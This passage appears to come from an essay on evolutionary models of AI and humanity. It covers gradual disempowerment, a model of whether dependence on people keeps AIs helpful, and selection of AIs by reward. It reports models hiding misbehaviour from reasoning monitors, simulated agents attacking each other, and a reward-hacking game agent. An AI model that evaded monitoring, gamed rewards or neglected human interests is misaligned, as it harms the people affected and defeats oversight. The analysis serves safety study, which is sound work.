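The sixth premise is that AIs would lose little by leaving humans out. In Choi and Bowles's model, the benefit of tolerance comes only from g, the gain from trade with outsiders. In the worked encounter, trade was worth 0.012 to each tolerant member of the first group. If the outsiders' goods lost nine-tenths of their value, trade would be worth 0.0012, and if the outsiders had nothing to offer, it would be worth nothing.

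The loss of trade removes the advantage of tolerance, so tolerant and parochial individuals then do equally well in peacetime. But it doesn't give hostility an advantage. Hostility spreads only if hostile individuals or their group can take something from outsiders, as the winners of a war take land.

Neglect therefore requires fewer assumptions than hostility. In the formula from the first section, a system that neglects humans gives them a weight, γ, of zero. It would sacrifice nothing to hurt them or to spare them. If a data centre and a town needed the same river, the system would give no weight to the town's need for water.

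The kind of competition may also affect how AIs treat each other. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which language-model agents competed either to survive or to reproduce. Attacks made up 9 to 14% of actions when survival was moderately hard. There were no attacks when every agent survived but not all could reproduce. The paper attributes this behaviour to what the models had learned from human writing, so the simulations show how the models respond to different pressures but don't show what they would evolve into.

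*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how humans could lose almost everything without any hostility. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want.

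If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that keeps humans making its decisions loses to one that lets AI decide. People may stay rich but lose their influence. In a harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

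This is what a fall in g would look like in a modern economy. But the argument does not depend on premises two to five. If AI systems were cheaper and more useful than people, humans could end up outside the group even if those systems never helped or recognised each other, and so never became parochial altruists.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. The criticism matters because people would keep some bargaining power if there were important jobs that AI could not do. Kulveit and colleagues also accept that people might live well as owners of capital or on payments from the state. But they worry that people who depend on such income, and contribute nothing, would have little power to defend it.

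### Could dependence on humans protect us?

Lo and Zhao study whether depending on people would lead AI to help them. In their model, each AI copy either uses a share of its resources to help people or uses them all to make more copies. Occasionally, every copy of a model fails at once, perhaps because of a flaw in their shared software, and people then restore some of the copies. Helping people slows a model's growth in normal times, but if people prefer to restore helpful copies, it also protects the model after a failure.

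Even if AI systems depend on people, selection will favour helpful models only if people favour the ones that helped them. Suppose that helpful AIs make people richer, and people then restore all models equally. Only the helpful models give something up, but every model benefits, as in a public goods game.

When people offer no other reward, the share of its activity that a model evolves to spend on helping them is

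p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1.

- p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use.
- c is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping.
- s is the chance that people restore a helpful copy. They restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.
- r is the difference between those two chances, 2s − 1.
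- h_A/h_H is the model's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it.

For illustration, suppose p is 2% and c is 5%. If people restore only helpful copies and the model can't restore itself, it evolves to spend 40% of its activity on helping people. If s is 90%, that share falls to 28%. If the model can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, the share drops to 3%. Once its ability to restore itself reaches about 23% of theirs, it stops helping people.

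This is a serious objection to relying on interdependence, because developers have good commercial reasons to build systems that recover from failures without human help. Lo and Zhao's model is a little reassuring about AI that can't restore itself at all. A shrinking human population makes such AI more vulnerable to failures, and they find that it then can't drive the number of humans to zero. But they also find that selection can preserve some helpfulness and still leave too little for humans to thrive.

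### Could people select AIs that treat them well?

People don't have to wait for failures. They can reward AI systems for treating people well, by buying them, funding them or giving them more computers. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours helping people all the time if

rB ≥ c

where B is the reward, measured as a share of a copy's normal growth. If helping costs 5% and the reward is 10%, r has to be at least 0.5. This means people have to reward at least 75% of helpful copies and at most 25% of unhelpful ones. Lo and Zhao compare the condition to the rule for kin selection, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. It also shows how carefully people would have to choose for domestication to keep AIs helpful.

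One difficulty is that people can reward only what they see. Lo and Zhao cite research in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In Lo and Zhao's own model, penalties fail to discourage misbehaviour if they are too weak and can make evasion more rewarding than compliance if they are too strong.

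Another difficulty is that checking how an AI treats others takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so each person selecting AIs does better by leaving the checking to someone else. People would have to solve this public goods problem before they could solve the one among AIs.

A central authority could do the checking for everyone. According to a statement from HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. This would deal with the free riders, but developers and governments everywhere would have to accept it. Whoever held that control could also breed AIs that were loyal to them.

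### Could developers train AIs to care about humans?

Some people hope that highly intelligent AIs would work out that they should care about humans, much as Singer thinks reasoning widens people's concern. Hendrycks replies that this would happen only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, applying them would be good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI might, for example, conclude that it should maximise pleasure and that replacing humans with AIs would be the most efficient way to do it.

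Developers could instead train AI systems directly to care about humans, whether or not humans are useful. Such concern is possible in principle, since people already care about hens and about severely disabled people who can't repay them.

The main evolutionary objection is that concern for humans puts AIs at a disadvantage, so AIs without it may spread faster. How fast depends on the size of the disadvantage. In the earlier example, a 3% disadvantage reduced a majority of 90% to a minority of 10% in about 150 generations. Lo and Zhao put one AI generation at roughly three months to a year, so the same change would take about 40 to 150 years. With a 20% disadvantage, it would take only 5 to 20 years.

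Developers could renew the training in every new model, an option missing from Choi and Bowles's simulation. They would have to keep doing it, though. Lo and Zhao find that helpfulness established under human control gradually erodes after the controls end, unless people keep rewarding it.

Training can also teach the wrong thing. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned a boat-racing game by trying to get the highest score. It went in circles, hitting the same three targets, and never finished the race. A model trained to satisfy its users might similarly learn to care about them rather than about people in general. People who never used it, or who stood in its users' way, would still be outsiders.
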